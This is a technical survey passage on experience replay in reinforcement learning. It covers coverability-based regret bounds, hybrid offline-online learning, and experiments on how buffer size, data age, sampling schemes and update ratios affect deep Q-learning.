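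Haußmann and colleagues use this condition for a single continuing trajectory, where averaging over actions cannot help. In their example, states and actions are numbers between 0 and 1, and the four features are the products of $(1-s,\,s)$ and $(1-a,\,a)$. The next state is drawn from a mixture, with weights $1-a$ and $a$, of two distributions that each have density at least $m$. The agent's actions have density at least $c_A$. In a round of $n$ transitions, $\lambda$ is at least $c_A m/72$ except with probability $6e^{-nm^2/288}$. With $m = 0.5$, $c_A = 0.1$ and 10,000 transitions per round, the transferred error is at most 38 times the root-mean-square error, except with probability of about one in a thousand. The loss of the final policy falls as $N^{-1/2}$ up to logarithmic factors, even though the actions are continuous.

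A weaker condition concerns only the actions. Suppose that in every state, the largest squared Bellman error over actions is at most $\Lambda$ times its average over uniformly random actions. This rules out large errors confined to tiny regions of the action space, and the rate is again $N^{-1/2}$ for fixed $\Lambda$. For the bumps used in the lower bound, $\Lambda$ has to grow as $N^{d_A/(d_A+2\beta)}$, so the slow rate returns.

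Both conditions depend on the function class being correctly specified. If the backup is nonlinear in a region without data, a linear fit to the data will not reveal it. The Bellman error of a neural network is generally not linear in fixed features, so the eigenvalue of its last-layer features does not give the same guarantee.

An agent can also collect data in the missing feature directions itself. Lin and colleagues assume that transition probabilities are linear in known features, but they need no coverage assumption. A bonus raises the estimated value of rarely observed regions, which draws the policy there. The buffer contains trajectories from many past policies, so averaging features over it does not give the current policy's average features. Lin and colleagues estimate these with a sequence of regressions on the stored transitions, working backwards through the episode.

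### Coverability

While an agent is exploring, the ratio between its current policy's distribution and the buffer average can be infinite in any round, because the policy can reach state-action pairs that earlier policies did not. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) limits how often this can happen by assuming that some fixed distribution covers every policy. The learner does not need to know this distribution or sample from it.

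Their measure, coverability, is the smallest concentrability coefficient that any data distribution could achieve. For episodes of $H$ steps,

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\ \max_{\pi,\,h}\ \max_{s,a}\ \frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)},$$

where $d_h^\pi$ is the distribution of state-action pairs at step $h$ under the policy $\pi$. It also equals

$$\max_h \sum_{s,a}\max_\pi d_h^\pi(s,a).$$

To see why, suppose that $C\mu_h$ is at least as large as every policy's distribution. Then it is at least as large as their pointwise maximum, and since $\mu_h$ sums to 1, the maximum sums to at most $C$. Conversely, dividing the maximum by its sum gives a distribution $\mu_h$ for which $C$ can equal that sum. Coverability is therefore small when the policies' distributions overlap and large when different policies visit different state-action pairs.

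$C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ can be far smaller than the number of states. In environments with a few hidden states, Chen and Jiang's result implies that it is at most the number of hidden states times the number of actions. Xie and colleagues show that it does not increase if the observations also contain noise that the agent cannot influence, such as a film playing in the background, even if that noise is correlated over time. The Bellman eluder dimension, which the original analysis of GOLF uses, can be arbitrarily large in such environments.

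Coverability does not help with continuous actions. Policies that each always take a different fixed action have no state-action pairs in common. There are infinitely many such policies, so $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is infinite, and a proof again has to average over actions or use the function class.

### From past data to the current policy

The derivation follows one step $h$ through $T$ rounds, in each of which the agent runs one episode and keeps all its data. Write $x$ for a state-action pair, $d_t$ for the distribution of round $t$, and $D_t = d_1 + \dots + d_{t-1}$ for the sum over earlier rounds. Let $C$ be the coverability coefficient and $\mu$ the distribution that achieves it, so that $d_t(x) \le C\mu(x)$. Regression on the whole buffer gives a Bellman error $g_t$ with

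$$\sum_x D_t(x)\,g_t(x)^2 \le c,$$

which is the earlier bound $c/n$ multiplied by the number of stored transitions. Suppose also that $|g_t|$ is at most 1.

A pair $x$ is unfamiliar in round $t$ if $D_t(x) < C\mu(x)$. Its probabilities over the rounds in which it is unfamiliar add up to at most $2C\mu(x)$, because the rounds before the last one contribute less than $C\mu(x)$ and the last one adds at most $C\mu(x)$. Together, unfamiliar pairs therefore contribute at most $2C$ to the total error over all rounds.

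For the familiar pairs, Cauchy–Schwarz over all rounds and pairs gives

$$\sum_{t,x} d_t(x)\,|g_t(x)| \le \sqrt{\sum_{t,x}\frac{d_t(x)^2}{D_t(x)}}\ \sqrt{\sum_{t,x}D_t(x)\,g_t(x)^2}.$$

The second square root is at most $\sqrt{cT}$. In the first, a familiar pair has $D_t \ge (D_t + C\mu)/2$, and one of the two factors $d_t$ is at most $C\mu$, so

$$\sum_t\frac{d_t(x)^2}{D_t(x)} \le 2\,C\mu(x)\sum_t\frac{d_t(x)}{D_t(x)+C\mu(x)} \le 4\,C\mu(x)\ln(1+T).$$

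The last sum grows only logarithmically, because every visit enlarges the denominators of all later terms. Adding up over the pairs and including the unfamiliar ones gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb{E}_{d_t}|g_t| \le 2C + 2\sqrt{C\,c\,T\ln(1+T)}.$$

With ten hidden states, four actions and $c = 50$, the average error per round is at most 0.33 after a million rounds and 0.038 after 100 million.

This inequality limits the sum over rounds but not the error in any particular round. Suppose there is a single decision with 1,000 actions, so $C$ is 1,000, and the agent tries a new action once every 1,000 rounds. Each time, the buffer holds no data on the new action, so the density ratio is infinite and the error can be 1. This can still happen close to round one million. Xie and colleagues therefore state their guarantee for a policy drawn at random from all the policies the agent has used, not for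 the last one.

The argument also needs a buffer that keeps everything. If the buffer holds only the latest $W$ rounds, pairs can become unfamiliar again after their data leave it. Splitting training into blocks of $W$ rounds and applying the same argument to each block bounds the average error by

$$\frac{2C}{W} + 2\sqrt{\frac{C\,c\ln(1+W)}{W}},$$

which does not shrink with more training. For a window of a million rounds and the numbers above, the limit stays at 0.33.

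A small error along the agent's own path does not make its policy good. An agent that never tries anything new can predict its own returns perfectly and still miss a much better policy. GOLF avoids this because its chosen function predicts at least the optimal return for the starting state. The regret in a round is then at most the predicted return minus the actual one, which equals the sum of the Bellman errors along the agent's own path. Combining this with the inequality, Xie and colleagues bound the regret of GOLF by the order of

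$$H\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,T\,\ln(TH|\mathcal F|/\delta)\,\ln T}.$$

The proof relies on the squared error, which is never negative, so errors under different past policies cannot cancel. The regression bound for squared errors needs Bellman completeness, and the paper leaves open whether coverability and realizability are enough without it. The paper also proves that covering one good policy is not enough for online learning. This is not surprising, since the optimal policy's own distribution always covers that policy.

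### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

Later work extends these steps to other kinds of feedback and other goals. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also bounds the data requirement by the coverability coefficient, but for agents that receive feedback on the outcome of an episode instead of a reward at every step. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) uses coverability for learning under a privacy constraint, which limits how much the algorithm's behaviour may reveal about any one person's data.

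*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) studies how to learn policies that still work if the environment changes within given limits. Its Bellman operator takes the worst case over those changes. The proof again bounds the sum of squared Bellman errors over past policies by a factor that depends on the permitted change, multiplied by the logarithm of a covering number. The cover must also include a second function class, which the algorithm uses to represent the worst case.

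### Adding a fixed data set to the buffer

GOLF's search for the most optimistic function is computationally infeasible, but data from a good policy can make it unnecessary. *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that starts with a fixed set of $T$ transitions for each step of the episode. The paper's algorithm, Hy-Q, adds one new transition per step in each of $T$ iterations, runs fitted Q-iteration on the fixed and new data together, and acts greedily.

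Optimism is unnecessary because the shortfall against any comparison policy $\pi^e$ splits into two parts. If $f$ is the fitted Q-function and $\pi^f$ its greedy policy, then

$$V^{\pi^e}-V^{\pi^f} \le \sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\pi^e}\big[Tf_{h+1}-f_h\big]+\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\pi^f}\big[f_h-Tf_{h+1}\big],$$

where $V^\pi$ is the expected return of $\pi$ and $T$ in front of a function is the Bellman operator. The first sum is at least the comparison policy's return minus the return that $f$ predicts, because $f$ never rates the comparison policy's action above its own greedy action. The second sum is the predicted return minus the actual return of $\pi^f$.

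The fixed data bound the first sum because they always make up at least half of the regression data, which keeps the average squared error under their distribution to at most $c/T$. If the comparison policy's density ratio to the fixed data is at most 10 and $c = 50$, the average error on its path is at most 0.022 per step after a million iterations. The second sum concerns the agent's own path, and coverability would bound it as derived above. Song and colleagues instead assume a low bilinear rank, which means roughly that the average Bellman errors along the agent's path are inner products of low-dimensional vectors.

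The fixed data need to cover a good policy, but they can also contain plenty of bad behaviour. Song and colleagues tested this on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, using 100,000 stored transitions. In the easiest version, all the transitions came from an expert policy. A random policy supplied 20% of them in the second version and half in the hardest. Hy-Q learned nearly ten times as fast as an exploration method that was designed for the game and used no stored data. Conservative Q-Learning, which trained on the stored data alone, failed in all three versions. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, did reasonably well in the first two and failed in the hardest. The neural version of Hy-Q takes minibatch steps instead of solving each regression, so these results support the idea of mixing data more than they support the exact theorem.

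Song and colleagues claim a theoretical advantage in computation, because each iteration needs only ordinary regressions. They cite an earlier analysis that found no statistical improvement from offline data in the tabular setting, where the algorithm stores a separate value for every state and action. *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023), however, proves a statistical benefit over purely offline and purely online learning in that setting.

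Even with fixed data, the density ratio is infinite if the stored continuous actions contain Gaussian noise and the comparison policy is deterministic. The first sum then needs one of the other transfers. *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation* (2026) combines stored data with exploration bonuses, so its analysis needs covers of both the Q-functions and the possible bonuses, and these covers must be fixed before the agent starts to interact.

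## Experiments on what the replay buffer contains

A larger replay buffer holds more distinct transitions, data from older policies and usually a wider range of states and actions. The theory treats these changes separately, and controlled experiments are designed to make one at a time. Most of these experiments measure the agent's return instead of its Bellman error, so they can test the direction of an effect predicted by the bounds but not its size.

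### Sample size in problems with known answers

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) used eight problems small enough to compute the exact Q-function, including grid mazes, a discretised pendulum and a random graph with 256 states. They started with fitted Q-iteration using exact backups, then used sampled transitions instead, and finally added a replay buffer. They averaged the results over five runs.

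More samples gave higher returns for a network with two layers of 256 units. To measure the regression error separately, Fu and colleagues recorded the sequence of Q-functions from one training run. They repeated each round's regression with the same targets but different data, and computed the exact Bellman error under the current policy's distribution. This error fell as they used more data from the current policy, consistent with the $c/n$ bound.

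The error was lowest when the data came from the replay buffer, even though older policies had collected much of it. The multiplicative transfer guarantees only that such data does no harm if the function class is complete. In the experiment the older data helped, presumably because the network generalised from it to the states that the current policy visits.

### Capacity and age on Atari

Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, separately varied the buffer's capacity and the age of its oldest data, measured in gradient steps since the agent collected the data. They ran Rainbow, an extension of DQN, three times on each of 14 Atari games. All agents took the same number of gradient steps. The table gives the median percentage change in performance relative to the standard capacity of one million and age of 250,000.

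| Age of oldest data | 100,000 transitions | 316,000 | 1 million | 3.2 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million steps | −75 | −77 | −77 | −72 | −55 |
| 2.5 million | −78 | −74 | −57 | −17 | +29 |
| 250,000 | −70 | −57 | 0 | +13 | +18 |
| 25,000 | −32 | +12 | +17 | not run | not run |

In the earlier bound $c/(Wb) + M\delta W/2$, for a window of $W$ rounds with $b$ new transitions each, $W$ corresponds to age and $Wb$ to capacity. Moving right along a row raises $b$, which lowers the statistical term, and moving down a column shortens the window, which lowers the drift term. Performance mostly improves in both directions.

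The main exception is the drop from +29 to +18 in the last column, which Fedus and colleagues trace to two games with very rare rewards, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Agents with only recent data seemed unable to find the rewards in these games, which suggests that they had lost coverage.

Both comparisons also change the total amount of experience, because a higher $b$ means more new transitions per gradient step. Comparing cells with the same ratio of capacity to age avoids this problem. At four new transitions per step, performance rises from −32 through 0 to +29 as the buffer grows from 100,000 to ten million, although its oldest data become a hundred times older. At 40 per step, a buffer of one million (+17) does about as well as one of ten million (+18). This fits the formula for the best window, which covers fewer rounds when the agent collects more data per round.

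### When a larger buffer makes no difference

The original DQN did not benefit from a larger replay buffer. Increasing its capacity from one million to ten million transitions changed performance by +0.1% when the replay ratio (gradient steps per new transition) was held fixed, and by −0.4% when the age of the oldest data was held fixed. Rainbow improved by 28.7% and 18.3%, respectively.

On 20 games, Fedus and colleagues added Rainbow's four extra components to DQN one at a time, and removed them from Rainbow one at a time. DQN gained from a larger buffer only when they added the $n$-step label, and Rainbow stopped gaining only when they removed it. This label, here with $n = 3$, is the sum of the next three rewards and the discounted best value three steps later.

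This is hard to reconcile with the theory. The policy that collected the data chose the actions that led to the second and third rewards, so the mean of the label is no longer the backup $T\bar Q$. Older data should make this bias worse, yet only learning with the biased label improves when the buffer holds older data.

Fedus and colleagues tested two explanations for why a larger buffer helps with three-step labels. The first is that a three-step label multiplies the network's own estimate by $\gamma^3$ instead of $\gamma$, which might make training more stable. But one-step labels with the factor $\gamma^3$ showed no gain from a larger buffer. The second is that a three-step label collects randomness from three transitions, and more distinct data can average out this noise. To reduce the noise, they turned off sticky actions, a setting in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous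 action. The gains from a larger buffer shrank but did not disappear, so noise explains only part of the effect.

Low noise could also explain why DQN gained nothing. Atari games are nearly deterministic without sticky actions, and even with them a one-step label has little noise for additional data to average out.

### Drift and the sampling distribution

Fu and colleagues computed the total variation distance between the training distributions of consecutive rounds. The distribution shifted most under prioritised sampling, followed by training on data from the current policy alone, and replay greatly reduced the shift. But the size of the shift had little relation to returns, and prioritised sampling did well despite its large shift.

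This result is consistent with the drift term. The experiment used exact backups and a large network, so the regression error was small wherever the data distribution had probability mass. When the old distribution covers the new one, the multiplicative bound implies that the error stays small even after a large shift.

With exact backups, Fu and colleagues got the best returns from broad distributions, such as uniform weights over all state-action pairs. With sampled data, uniform weights did worse than weights matching the current policy, reaching 19% of the expert's return against 45% for a network with two layers of 16 units, and 25% against 39% with 64 units per layer. This is probably because, under uniform weights, most of a limited sample consists of pairs that no good policy visits. In the random graph, which has 512 pairs, the density ratio under uniform data can be as high as 512.

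Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*, compared samplers with the same average recency. Their own sampler draws transition $i$ of a buffer with capacity $N$, counted from the oldest, with probability proportional to $2^{10i/(N-1)}$. In a full buffer of a million, the probability doubles every 100,000 places, so the newest transition is 1,024 times as likely as the oldest. On simulated humanoid tasks, they measured the area under the learning curve relative to uniform sampling from a million transitions:

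| Sampler | Change |
|---|---|
| Doubling probabilities, buffer of one million | +12.9% |
| Uniform, latest 300,000 | +4.6% |
| Emphasizing Recent Experience (ERE), an older method that favours recent windows | −41.4% |

By the formula for statistical error and drift, the first two samplers should perform alike. The average age of a draw is about 143,000 transitions under the doubling rule and 150,000 under the uniform window. An average with the doubling weights has the same variance as a uniform average over 288,000 transitions, if these are independent. The samplers differ in coverage, because the doubling rule still takes 12% of its draws from data older than 300,000 transitions. The experiment is therefore evidence that a little old data is worth keeping, although it measured learning speed and not the error on old states. The poor result for ERE depends on its settings, because a tuned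 version came close to the doubling rule on a similar benchmark.

The choice of sampler mattered most when the agent made few draws per new transition. For DQN on 56 Atari games, with eight draws per transition, the doubling rule improved the standard score by 18.9%. On a benchmark of 30 control tasks with many more draws, it improved the score by only 1.2%. The theory suggests that with enough optimisation, a sufficiently flexible network can fit old and new data at once, so their relative weights matter less.

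*Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) also measures drift directly, in language models trained with a method that learns a policy without a value function. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current policy and the policies that produced the replayed data. With a moderate limit on how far a replayed sample's policy could be from the current one, the divergence stayed near 0.002 throughout training, which bounds the total variation distance by about 0.03. With a loose limit, the divergence rose steadily. A very tight limit gave almost no divergence, but only because few samples qualified for replay.

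### Learning from another agent's buffer

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of agents with a variant of DQN. In each pair, an active agent played and filled the buffer, while a passive agent started from different random weights and trained on the same minibatches in the same order. The sample size and data distribution were therefore the same for both agents. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally did much worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

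The regression bound is the same for both agents, since it doesn't depend on the initial weights. But it only loosely limits the error on actions that are rare in the data. If the active agent explores with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and there are ten actions, each non-greedy action makes up 0.1% of the records in a state. A root-mean-square error of 0.1 then allows an error of up to about 3.2 in the value of that action. Only the active agent can correct an overestimate by trying the action.

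Ostrovski and colleagues narrowed down the cause with further tests, mostly on four games with at least five runs each. To test the role of bootstrapping, the use of the network's own estimates in the labels, they trained the passive agent on the active agent's labels. The passive agent stopped overestimating, but it still failed to learn well on all but the easiest games. They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but does not cause it.

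In another experiment, they copied a trained agent, froze the original and continued to train the copy on data from the frozen policy. The copy's performance collapsed quickly on all but the easiest games, even though the data covered its initial policy perfectly and came from a fixed distribution, which theorists usually regard as the easy case. Performance also collapsed when the copy only had to predict the observed returns, without bootstrapping. It predicted these returns well on the data, but it misjudged rare actions and then chose some of them.

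This agrees with the theory of coverage, particularly the earlier eleven-action example, in which plain fitted Q-iteration fails even though the data cover a good policy. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution unless strong regularisation or other built-in assumptions stabilise it.

When the passive agent had collected 10% to 20% of the data in its minibatches itself, the gap to the active agent shrank substantially, and at 50% it closed. In the multiplicative bound, these shares correspond to $\alpha = 0.1$, $0.2$ and $0.5$, so the root-mean-square error under the agent's own distribution is at most 3.2, 2.2 and 1.4 times the error on the mixture. More exploration by the active agent also narrowed the relative gap, whereas a larger buffer for the passive agent mainly delayed the decline in its performance.

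The gap also depended on the network. On small control problems, it shrank with wider networks and grew with deeper ones. When the passive agent shared all layers except the last with the active agent, and trained only the last layer, it performed as well as the active agent. Its Q-function was then linear in features it could not change, which resembles the setting in which a few well-spread data points determine the function everywhere. But the features came from active learning, so the experiment does not show that linearity alone was enough.

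### Many updates per transition

Drawing more samples from the same buffer often hurts performance in practice, and the passive agent in the experiments above did worse with more updates. In theory, extra draws should not hurt, because they reduce sampling noise until only the error from the buffer itself remains.

Fu and colleagues also found that an intermediate number of gradient steps per sample worked best in their small problems. With too many, the agent sometimes learned quickly at first and then fell behind. They also gave the algorithm an unrealistic advantage by stopping each regression at the network with the lowest true Bellman error or the highest return, which improved results modestly. The minimum of the sample loss, which the theorems assume the optimiser reaches, was therefore not the best place to stop. This is consistent with the bounds, which are too loose for realistic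 networks to rule out overfitting.

Overfitting can be detected by measuring the error on transitions withheld from training. *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* (2023) compares several diagnostics on seven simulated control tasks. At high update ratios, the error on withheld transitions was a more reliable sign of failure than overestimated Q-values.

Experiments on network size clearly conflict with the bounds, in which estimation error grows with the network. Fu and colleagues found that large networks gave better results despite overfitting. Small networks ended far from the best Q-function they could represent because their function class is not Bellman complete. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) reports that larger networks also tolerate larger minibatches before the error on withheld data rises. It attributes overfitting mainly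 to poor labels rather than too little data, and larger networks produce better labels.

Part of the harm from frequent updates is unrelated to the number of transitions. Nikishin and colleagues showed in 2022 that a network that overfits its earliest data may be unable to learn well later, which they call primacy bias. Their remedy periodically resets the network's weights but keeps the buffer. If the stored data were the problem, a new network trained on them should fail too. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) notes that resets cause regular drops in performance and that nobody fully understands why they work. It presents normalisation, which keeps the network's internal values in a limited range, as a gentler alternative. Regression bounds don't account for this loss of the ability to learn, because they assume that every round finds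 the best fit regardless of the starting weights.

The best update ratio also differs between environments. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), an agent improved steadily with more updates on the Atari game BankHeist, but did best with few updates on Breakout. The algorithm already included resets, so resetting does not remove the limit.

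### Large simulators and small buffers

Simulators that run thousands of environments at once generate new data quickly. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains robots in 1,024 parallel environments and takes two gradient steps, with minibatches of 2,048, for every 1,024 new transitions. Each transition is drawn four times on average, half as often as in DQN. Transitions collected at the same moment in different environments are also independent given the policy, which avoids much of the correlation that Halgryn and colleagues measured along single trajectories.

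In four robot simulations, performance improved as the buffer grew to ten million transitions. A buffer of 50 million slowed learning because the agent sampled recent data less often, but it could lead to slightly higher final performance. The ten-million buffer is ten times the size of DQN's, yet its oldest data are only about 20,000 gradient steps old, compared with 250,000 for DQN. A large buffer therefore need not contain very outdated data if the agent collects quickly. The results are plotted against computing time, so they do not show how many transitions each setting needs.

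Kim and colleagues also compared a million transitions from the buffer with a million from the final policy, on a task in which a robot hand turns a cube. The buffer covered a much broader range of cube positions and finger movements. Because both sets are the same size, the comparison isolates the effect of replay on coverage, but it is visual and shows only a few dimensions.

*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) removes both the replay buffer and the target network. Its Parallelised Q-Network (PQN) trains on the latest batch from many environments, and normalisation inside the network keeps training stable. As in the analysis by Haußmann and colleagues, new batches avoid the dependence between stored labels and later targets. However, that analysis assumes that the target stays fixed during the regression, whereas PQN computes labels with the network it is training. The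 data also cover only what recent policies visit, so PQN relies on the variety of its parallel environments.

When experience is limited, a small buffer can work if the algorithm chooses its contents and labels carefully. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) tests a buffer that holds the latest 10,000 transitions and a selection of older ones, and links successive multi-step labels so that each reaches further into the future. On 12 Atari games, a version with 100,000 transitions outperformed an ordinary buffer of the same size. A version with 20,000 transitions did at least as well as a buffer of a million on five of the games. Filling the older part with a random sample of past data gave poor results, similar to those of a small buffer of recent transitions with ten-step labels. The number of distinct transitions therefore doesn't reliably indicate a buffer's value when the labels change, and bounds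 for one-step regression do not cover that case.
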